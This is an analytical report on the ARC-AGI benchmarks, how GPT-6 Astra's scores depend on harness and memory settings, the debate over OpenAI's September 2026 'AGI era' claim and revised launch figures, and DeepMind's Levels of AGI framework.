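By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 percent. A system from the company Poetiq that used Gemini 3 Pro to repeatedly revise its own answers reached 54 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent in July 2026.

On 25 March, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presented the third version, which replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, cd82, the player controls a bucket. One key rotates it and another dips it in paint. The aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner.

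ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models failed at this. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did, but it never connected them with the pattern and scored zero. GPT-5.5 treated the game as a simulation of falling sand. Over the whole test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

| Version | Released | What it added | Early score | Later score |
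|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles with unfamiliar rules | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Rules that the solver has to combine | 3.0% (o3) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, the second about 16 months, and the third just over five months. When the third came out, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* already described the first two as effectively saturated.

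GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the third version of ARC-AGI in July 2026. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score scandalously bad compared with people but scandalously good compared with other models, since it was about 18 times GPT-5.5's. He noted that extending the chart's trend line would put saturation at the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached saturation in less than two months. In November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent.

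### The scoring rule of the third version

ARC Prize scores each level of a game by comparing the number of moves the AI makes with a human baseline. The level score is (h/a)², where h is the human number and a is the AI's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 moves and the AI 100, which earns the AI (10/100)², or 1 percent. With 20 moves, it would earn 25 percent. Only moves that affect the game are counted, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

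The example of 100 moves is slightly misleading. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that, to save money, ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human number of moves. If the human number is 10, an AI that needed 100 moves would be cut off at 50 and score zero for that level.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Opus 4.7 solved the first of seven levels in the game ka59 in 37 moves and then got stuck. The seven weights add up to 28, so a perfect score on the first level would have been worth 3.6 percent of the game. Opus got 2.04 percent, which implies a human baseline of about 28 moves for that level.

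Accounts of the rule disagree about which human sets the baseline because ARC Prize changed it. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and no level could score more than 100 percent. Under the new rule, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates to 14 April, the baseline is the median player among those who finished the level. A level can now score up to 115 percent, so a fast level can make up for a slow one in the same game, but the overall score still can't exceed 100 percent.

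Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 60 moves. The old baseline would be 24, the second-lowest count, and the new one would be 30, the median. An AI that took 30 moves would score 64 percent under the old baseline and 100 percent under the new one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline depended too much on luck, since in at least one game an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. All of GPT-6 Astra's results use the median.

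The median player does not represent a typical person, because many people never finish. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. In its data for the 25 public games, people finished 42 percent of attempts (145 of 342). ARC Prize deliberately made those games easier than the private ones. Alberto's claim that humans reliably score above 90 percent is therefore wrong if it refers to individuals.

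*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a related problem in the second version: some tasks that very few people can solve will meet the two-solver requirement by chance. The third version has the same problem. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it.

Critics also object to the formula. *momom2's Shortform* argues that the human baseline is noisy and that squaring punishes below-human play for no good reason. ARC Prize says it uses squaring to penalise systems that try moves almost at random until something works. Squaring probably matters less for the newest models than this dispute suggests, because ARC Prize found that they usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Their scores therefore depend mostly on how many games they work out.

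### GPT-6 Astra's two runs

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 games that it had kept from the public, using two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

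| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
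| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort makes a very large difference to the model's performance without the adapter and almost none with it. In the standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason privately has to write down more of its thinking, and what it writes is kept for the next move.

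With the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that the number of moves would still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it did not.

The human players were not necessarily trying to save moves. They got about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, which rewards playing quickly. But the AI wasn't told to save moves either, only that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win.

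People still cost much less than the AI. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If they finish 42 percent of their attempts, as in the public games, that comes to about $35 per finished game, or a tenth of the AI's cost. ARC Prize also prices the electricity a human brain would use at less than a tenth of a cent per game. GPT-6 Astra therefore meets the definition's standard of human efficiency on these games if efficiency is measured in moves, but not if it is measured in money or energy.

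### Which number describes the model

The argument for the 99.9 percent score is that the adapter gives GPT-6 Astra a kind of memory similar to what the human players had, without telling it anything about the games. The human players remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. If they had forgotten everything except a page of notes after every move, they would have played worse, but nobody would have concluded that they were bad at learning.

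Chollet accepted much of this argument in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran the test with preserved reasoning and condensed records and scored 38.3 percent instead of 7.8. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if the company reported them and the cost.

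ARC Prize's original objection to harnesses doesn't apply to the adapter, because OpenAI's memory features don't contain human ideas about how to play the games. The harnesses that researchers had built around three of the public games did contain such ideas. With one of those harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game but stayed at 0 on a different one.

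The best argument for using the 62.7 percent score is that comparisons between companies need common conditions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter but 70.3 percent in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2. The choice of harness therefore decides which company is ahead. ARC Prize also can't see the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's adapter carries forward. Deciding what to write down is a useful ability too, for example when one worker hands a project to another. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

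The 99.9 percent score is the better measure of whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game with as little experience as a person, because the people had their memories too. The lower score is better for ranking models. It also shows that GPT-6 Astra's ability depends heavily on OpenAI's way of preserving its reasoning, which a buyer using other software might not get. Neither score is misleading in the way Meta's rating for Llama 4 was, because ARC Prize published both and labelled the conditions.

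Mixing results from different setups is misleading. ARC Prize's list of results puts GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent and GPT-6's 99.95 percent in the same column, although the first comes from the standard harness and the second matches the adapter run. It is fairer to compare the models in the same setup, where the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in the standard harness, or from 38.3 to 99.9 percent with preserved reasoning. Either way, most of the improvement came from the model.

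### What else could produce a high score

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer can train a model on puzzles like those in the test without seeing the test itself. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this can cover so many kinds of puzzle that hardly any in the test are really new to the model.

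ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, though it can't say whether anyone intended it. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and each number stands for a colour that ARC Prize chose. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions hadn't mentioned colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, but ARC Prize does not know how much this raised the model's score.

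In response, ARC Prize made the private games of the third version deliberately unlike the public ones. The same shortcut is now harder but still possible, because developers have been able to study sample games since July 2025 and can build their own. ARC Prize reports no sign that OpenAI used this shortcut for GPT-6 Astra. In one game, the model invented a kind of algebra to track the lengths and positions of moving parts, which looks more like working out rules than recalling them. But training on many similar games could also produce that habit, so the replays don't rule out such training.

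The annual contest shows how well a specialised system can do. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from one of the winners, says that ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who worked with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian research group, came first of 3,543 teams on the second version of the test with 91.25 percent. The previous year's winner scored 24 percent. Four teams passed the 85 percent threshold for the grand prize, which nobody had won before.

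Tufa Labs won on the third version of ARC-AGI with 72.56 percent, and Chen came second of 4,923 teams, 1.4 points behind. Faisal notes that its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The winning systems are open source and work offline. Entries for the third version had nine hours on a single graphics processor, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

Tufa Labs thus did better than GPT-6 Astra did in the standard harness, although on a different set of hidden games. Nobody would call a system built to win one contest AGI. Much simpler programs can also make some progress. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a small neural network won a preview contest for the third version with 12.58 percent, mainly by learning which moves changed the screen. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes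 a program by Case and Danger that scored 13.33 percent on public puzzles from the second version. It has no neural network and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

A score means little until we know how the system got it. GPT-6 Astra's result is better evidence of general ability than Tufa Labs' because the same model also writes software and does office work. But that means much of the evidence for generality comes from those other abilities rather than from the games.

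Low scores can also mislead, because a person sees the grid as a picture while a model may receive it as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance on the third version of the test depends on perception, not planning. If so, the scores below 1 percent in March 2026 were weaker evidence about models' ability to learn than ARC Prize thought. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* denies that perception was the obstacle, and points out that Opus 4.6 received the same numbers when it scored 97.1 percent on one game with a special harness. This shows that the model could read the grid well enough in that game, but the harness may have helped by making the grid easier to interpret.

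### Whether new versions move the goalposts

Chollet, a sceptic of language models, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast* describes Patel as happy that Chollet's test had drawn "a line in the sand" instead of moving the goalposts. Within months o3 had passed the test, and a harder version followed. The same has now happened with the second and third versions. Critics compare this to saying that chess requires general intelligence, then switching to Go once a computer wins at chess.

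"On the Measure of Intelligence", the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, gives the critics some support. It argued that the test could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons between AI and people. If that was right, o3's score of 87.5 percent should have counted as strong evidence of that kind of intelligence.

ARC Prize replies that the tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, so they have to change as AI improves, and that passing them was never meant to establish AGI. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will instead have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched the third version that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It kept to this position in September 2026, when it called GPT-6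 Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, while OpenAI used the model's score to support its claim of an "AGI era".

The charge of moving the goalposts mostly fails for the third version. Chollet published his finish line more than a year before that version came out, so ARC Prize didn't invent it to explain away GPT-6 Astra. As a defence of the second version, it could look like an excuse, because he published it in the same month that o3 beat the first.

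ARC Prize has not treated success and failure evenly. When it published its human data in spring 2026, it wrote that "we do not yet have AGI" and called the data "the receipt". If failing the test is evidence that a system is not AGI, passing must be some evidence that it is. Suppose we give a system a 20 percent chance of being AGI before the test, and any AGI would pass. If 30 percent of systems that are not AGI would also pass, success raises the chance to 45 percent. If 90 percent of them would pass, it rises only to about 22 percent. The success of specialised contest systems suggests that systems that are not AGI can pass more easily than ARC Prize once thought. That is a good reason not to declare AGI, but also a reason to doubt that the test was ever a good measure of the remaining gap.

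ARC Prize gives another reason for caution: its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But this was equally true in March, when ARC Prize presented the low scores as a measure of how far AI was from human adaptability.

The fourth version may be harder to defend against the charge. Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to release it in early 2027 and that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. ARC Prize has also mentioned possibly testing AI that improves itself. The earlier versions used tasks that ordinary people could do, at least in principle, and Chollet's standard for AGI depends on this. Most people have never made a scientific discovery. If ordinary people do badly on the new test, an AI's failure won't show that it falls short of them, and by Chollet's standard it won't count against AGI. ARC Prize can avoid the problem by testing members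 of the public again and publishing how many succeed.

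## OpenAI's claim of an "AGI era" in September 2026

ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra AGI, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to doing so. He ended a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day of the launch, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's written announcement made no such claim. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

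### What each of them said

Brockman's statements at the briefing differed in strength. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he said "I think it might be about this model" when discussing the arrival of AGI. A reporter then asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, according to the Israeli news report *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* (ynet). *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (TechRepublic, 2026) quotes his answer: "For me personally, I do think we're there".

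Brockman also declined to formally declare AGI. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that when someone asked whether OpenAI was doing so, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

He was vaguer about the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the AGI era had begun, but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He said he had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. The word "era" suits this view because an era can begin without any particular system having met a definition.

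That spring, Brockman had said he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to an article excerpted in Ground News' *GPT Reasoning Models Have "Line of Sight" to AGI*. He could have meant that OpenAI was most of the way to AGI, or that he was 70 to 80 percent convinced it had arrived. On either reading, nobody can check whether Astra closed the gap without knowing what was missing.

In OpenAI's launch post, the letters "AGI" appear only in the name of the ARC-AGI tests. A follow-up post for business customers, published the next week, doesn't claim AGI either. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports, though he also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

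Much of the press attributed the claim to OpenAI itself. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, opens by reporting that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, then quotes the Charter's definition as if OpenAI had measured the model against it. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), is blunter than the article, in which Brockman leaves readers to decide whether Astra qualifies. Brockman's view was distinct from the company's, but OpenAI can't have been surprised that reporters blurred the two, since he was its president and was speaking at its own briefing.

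Huang's post had no such qualifications. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company, Crusoe, built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI".

Huang had said in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI was here. The definition he accepted then required an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Most people would fail that test, but a system could pass it with one lucky product and without the breadth the Charter requires. Fortune (2026) notes that days earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a much broader test, which compares AI with people on ten mental faculties. TechSpot (2026) compares Huang's two declarations and says that in both he sounds like someone trying to sell more chips.

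### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI's strongest evidence was in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, where the best previous score in the launch post was 87.8 percent. It also produced new results, which no model could have memorised. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved one part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes, and nobody had improved that part for more than 80 years.

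Brockman put more weight on computer use. According to Franzen, he argued that programmers have had to write a separate connector for each program an AI needs to operate. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard could, in principle, operate any program that people can. This is a good argument for generality because it concerns the range of tasks a system can attempt rather than its score on one of them.

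The computer-use results are less decisive than the argument for an AGI era. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent, only 2.4 points below Astra. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

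Astra also scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a set of business tasks that span several applications, compared with 18.1 percent for Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version and found that Astra completed every objective, without breaking any rules, on 41.6 percent of tasks. With partial credit, the score was 68.5 percent. The lower figure matters more for a definition that requires "highly autonomous" systems, because someone has to find and finish the other 58 percent of tasks.

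Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. Brockman came closest in the Stratechery interview, when the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. He replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. That answers one objection to current models, but Brockman didn't specify how much a system must learn or how well.

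In the same interview, Brockman praised the computing pioneer Alan Turing for noticing that "intelligent" had no clear meaning and instead proposing a test that a machine could pass or fail, but he himself did not propose such a test for AGI.

### The missing test of paid work

OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, either at launch or in the follow-up post about business work. TechRepublic calls this odd, since GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work and the Charter defines AGI by such work. The launch post includes tests of office tasks, but none compares Astra's work with a professional's.

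Astra may polish its work less than Sol does, which would hurt it on GDPval, where appearance affects the grades. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside evaluator, ran Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval and found that it scored about 45 points lower than Sol, which means it would win about 44 percent of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns (rounds of work) per task, compared with 45 for Sol. On a separate test of long office projects, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

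A GDPval score might still have looked impressive. GPT-5.5 had already matched or beaten professionals in most comparisons, and Sol scored well above GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark. If Astra was only slightly behind Sol, it probably also matches or beats professionals most of the time. Its score would then have supported Brockman's claim, but it would also have made Astra look like a step backwards from Sol, which cost less than half as much per token.

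Astra's score of 20.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index in November is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it falls far short of showing that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### A flat score on a general index

Artificial Analysis also combines many benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. On the version in use at launch, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI published these figures in its launch post. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves Artificial Analysis's first summary, which described Astra's performance on the index as "similar" to Sol's.

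The firm then changed the index twice in less than a week. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a saturated science test, added two tests of professional work, and doubled the weight of private questions to 40 percent. Astra's lead over Sol grew to 4 points. By 9 September the firm had also added its version of AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of command-line work.

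| Version of the index | Astra's lead over Sol | Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (at launch) | 0.3 points | 4.5 points behind |
| 4.2 (4 September) | 4 points | Behind |
| 4.3 (by 9 September) | 6 points | Tied at 53 |

The two tests added in the last revision account for about 2.3 of the 6 points. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench, which counts for 10 percent of the index, and by about 8.5 points on AutomationBench, which counts for 5 percent.

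Artificial Analysis says it had planned these changes for months as part of a larger update and had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. Harder tests are a sensible response to saturation, and the flat score at launch therefore probably understated Astra's progress. But the revisions also show how much a "general" score depends on the choice of tests.

None of the three versions put Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If broad test performance made Astra AGI, the same standard would make Claude Fable 5.1 AGI too.

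### Changes to the launch figures

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. in New York on 3 September, withdrew it, and had it back online by about 5 p.m. The company first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found several figures had changed, some more than once.

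| Figure | First version | Later versions | Effect on how Astra looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6% (draft for the press) | 99.9% | Better |
| Astra, coding at the command line | 57.7% | 57.9% | Slightly better |
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | Better, then reversed |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | Worse, then reversed |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78%, then 83%, then 87.8% | Better, then reversed |
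| Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | Better, then reversed |
| Sol, attacks on recently found software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5%, then 5.5% | Worse, then reversed |
| Claude Fable 5.1, health questions | 56.6% | 58.1% | Worse |
| Claude Opus 5, health questions | 54.5% | 56.4% | Worse |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had fixed the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It said Sol's 11.5 percent came from a level of reasoning effort that customers couldn't buy. Restoring Sol's score to 5.5 percent made Astra's lead look larger, but it also made the comparison fairer to anyone choosing between the two products.

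Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected benchmaxxing. They told Forlini that a company can rerun a test under different conditions very quickly, and that "it's better for their marketing". They also complained that the technical document published with Astra gives barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. This makes the figure almost impossible to interpret. Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51 percent on its own test, down from 92 percent for Sol. The two tests evidently measure different things, but OpenAI published too little for readers to work out why one rate is twelve times the other.

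The change on ARC-AGI-3 fits the charge best. The draft gave Astra's score as 98.6 percent, and the final post gave it as 99.9 percent. These match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively, in runs with OpenAI's memory features, so OpenAI seems to have swapped one result for the other. The average across all six effort levels was 98.3 percent, so choosing the best added about 1.6 points. OpenAI disclosed the practice in a note that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

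The other changes give the charge less support. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought late revisions were normal, and these went in both directions. The two that helped Astra most, on hallucination and on Fable 5.1's mathematics, did not last. The mathematics scores also move in large steps because the test is small. They are consistent with a set of about 41 problems, where a drop from 87.8 to 78 percent means four fewer correct answers.

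These revisions matter more for whether people can trust a company's comparison with its competitors than for whether Astra is AGI, and a reader's view on the latter should not depend on any of them.

### Older tests and a stronger model

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, tried to supply the criterion that Brockman and Huang had left out. A week after the launch, it compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over many decades. Because these tests are older than Astra, nobody could have chosen them to make it look good or bad.

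The tests have very different requirements. Turing's imitation game requires conversation that people can't tell from a human's. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. For both, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. In the Coffee Test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires machines to be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do, so it is a precursor of the Charter's definition.

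The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed. The comparison therefore can't show whether Astra is AGI, but it shows how selective the launch evidence was, since mathematics, software and grid games cover only part of what people have meant by general intelligence.

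The society also warned against giving one model credit for another's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, so the discovery is evidence about that model rather than Astra. The evidence about Astra is that it then helped to put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and to verify it.

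This objection applies fully to Huang, who credited Astra. It is weaker against Brockman's statement that "we're there", because "we" could mean OpenAI and everything it had built. If he meant the internal model, he may have had better evidence than he could show reporters. Outsiders would then have even less evidence for judging his claim, because they couldn't test that model.

### Critics and defenders

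Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Marcus said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". This is hard to dispute as a criticism of Huang's post. The post gave the number of chips used to train Astra, which is evidence of the training's cost rather than the model's intelligence.

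Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted the claim. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this counts against AGI only if AGI must match people at everything. The Charter's definition covers "most" work, so a system could meet it while failing at something easy. Walsh's stronger objection is that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, how well a system adapts to new problems.

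Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's definitions. She said that what counts as AGI under the Charter's wording depends on what societies choose to pay for, and that OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans or at what. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument supports calling the claim unproven rather than false, since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

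Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, defends the claim that AGI has arrived, though at a low level. It accuses independent critics of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. It says Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI but then switched to a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which almost no human could do. This criticism of the list is fair, because a system can be general without being excellent.

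For Astra to mark the start of the AGI era, Brockman would need a definition of AGI that Astra meets and Sol does not. If AGI only has to be general and barely competent, earlier models could also qualify, and the era would have begun before September 2026. If AGI has to outperform people at most paid work, the published evidence does not show that Astra qualifies.

Astra did score far higher than Sol on a few tests, including ARC-AGI-3 in either harness and AutomationBench, where it more than doubled Sol's score. Other scores hardly changed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Astra scored 91.5 percent and Sol 90.4. Someone could use the large jumps to argue that Astra crossed a threshold, but Brockman didn't, and the argument would have been more convincing if he had named the tests in advance.

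### Who stood to gain

Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web, and expected to supply the 400,000 additional chips that Huang mentioned. Crusoe was raising about $3 billion, and lenders may like the idea of financing the birthplace of AGI. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh said the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Marcus also has a stake, because he has publicly bet on the other side.

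Investors seem to have been unimpressed, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His essay makes it harder to see the whole episode as a sales campaign, although warnings about a product's power can also attract attention to it.

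### How far "benchmark hacking" fits

The charge of benchmark hacking fits poorly if it means that OpenAI inflated its scores. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 test itself. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 59.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly above the 57.9 percent that OpenAI reported. OpenAI also published results that made Astra look worse than its competitors, which a company determined to mislead would have left out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent.

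OpenAI chose its evidence in Astra's favour by reporting the best effort level for each test and leaving out GDPval. This is ordinary marketing, and readers could see some of it in the footnotes. The selection becomes more serious when the company's president uses the same launch to suggest that AGI has arrived, because GDPval is the test closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

Nadella objected more broadly to companies "self-claiming some AGI milestone", which describes Brockman's remarks well. OpenAI built the model, ran most of the tests in the launch post and chose which to publish. Its president then announced an AGI era without saying what evidence would have counted against the claim. Huang didn't build Astra, but he sold the chips and gave even less of an argument. "Hacking" still seems the wrong word for what Brockman and Huang did, since it implies that there was a test to cheat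 on.

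## Grading general ability: DeepMind's levels and a psychometric score

Brockman and Huang treated AGI as a yes-or-no question and named no test that could settle it. Two groups of researchers had already proposed grading it instead. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published a set of levels that compares AI with skilled people. In October 2025 a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety adapted the structure of IQ tests and scored GPT-5 at 57 percent.

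### The Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DeepMind's levels, compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness is irrelevant. It should cover the range of tasks and how well the system performs them. It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system should qualify if it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. Testers should choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically. Finally, a definition should describe a path with stages, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

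The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, for narrow and general systems.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
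| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging AGI" because they thought the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right.

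The grid helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at Level 1, most older definitions at Level 2, and OpenAI's Charter at Level 4. The last placement is debatable because the Charter's phrase "outperform humans" could mean beating the typical professional, which requires only Level 2.

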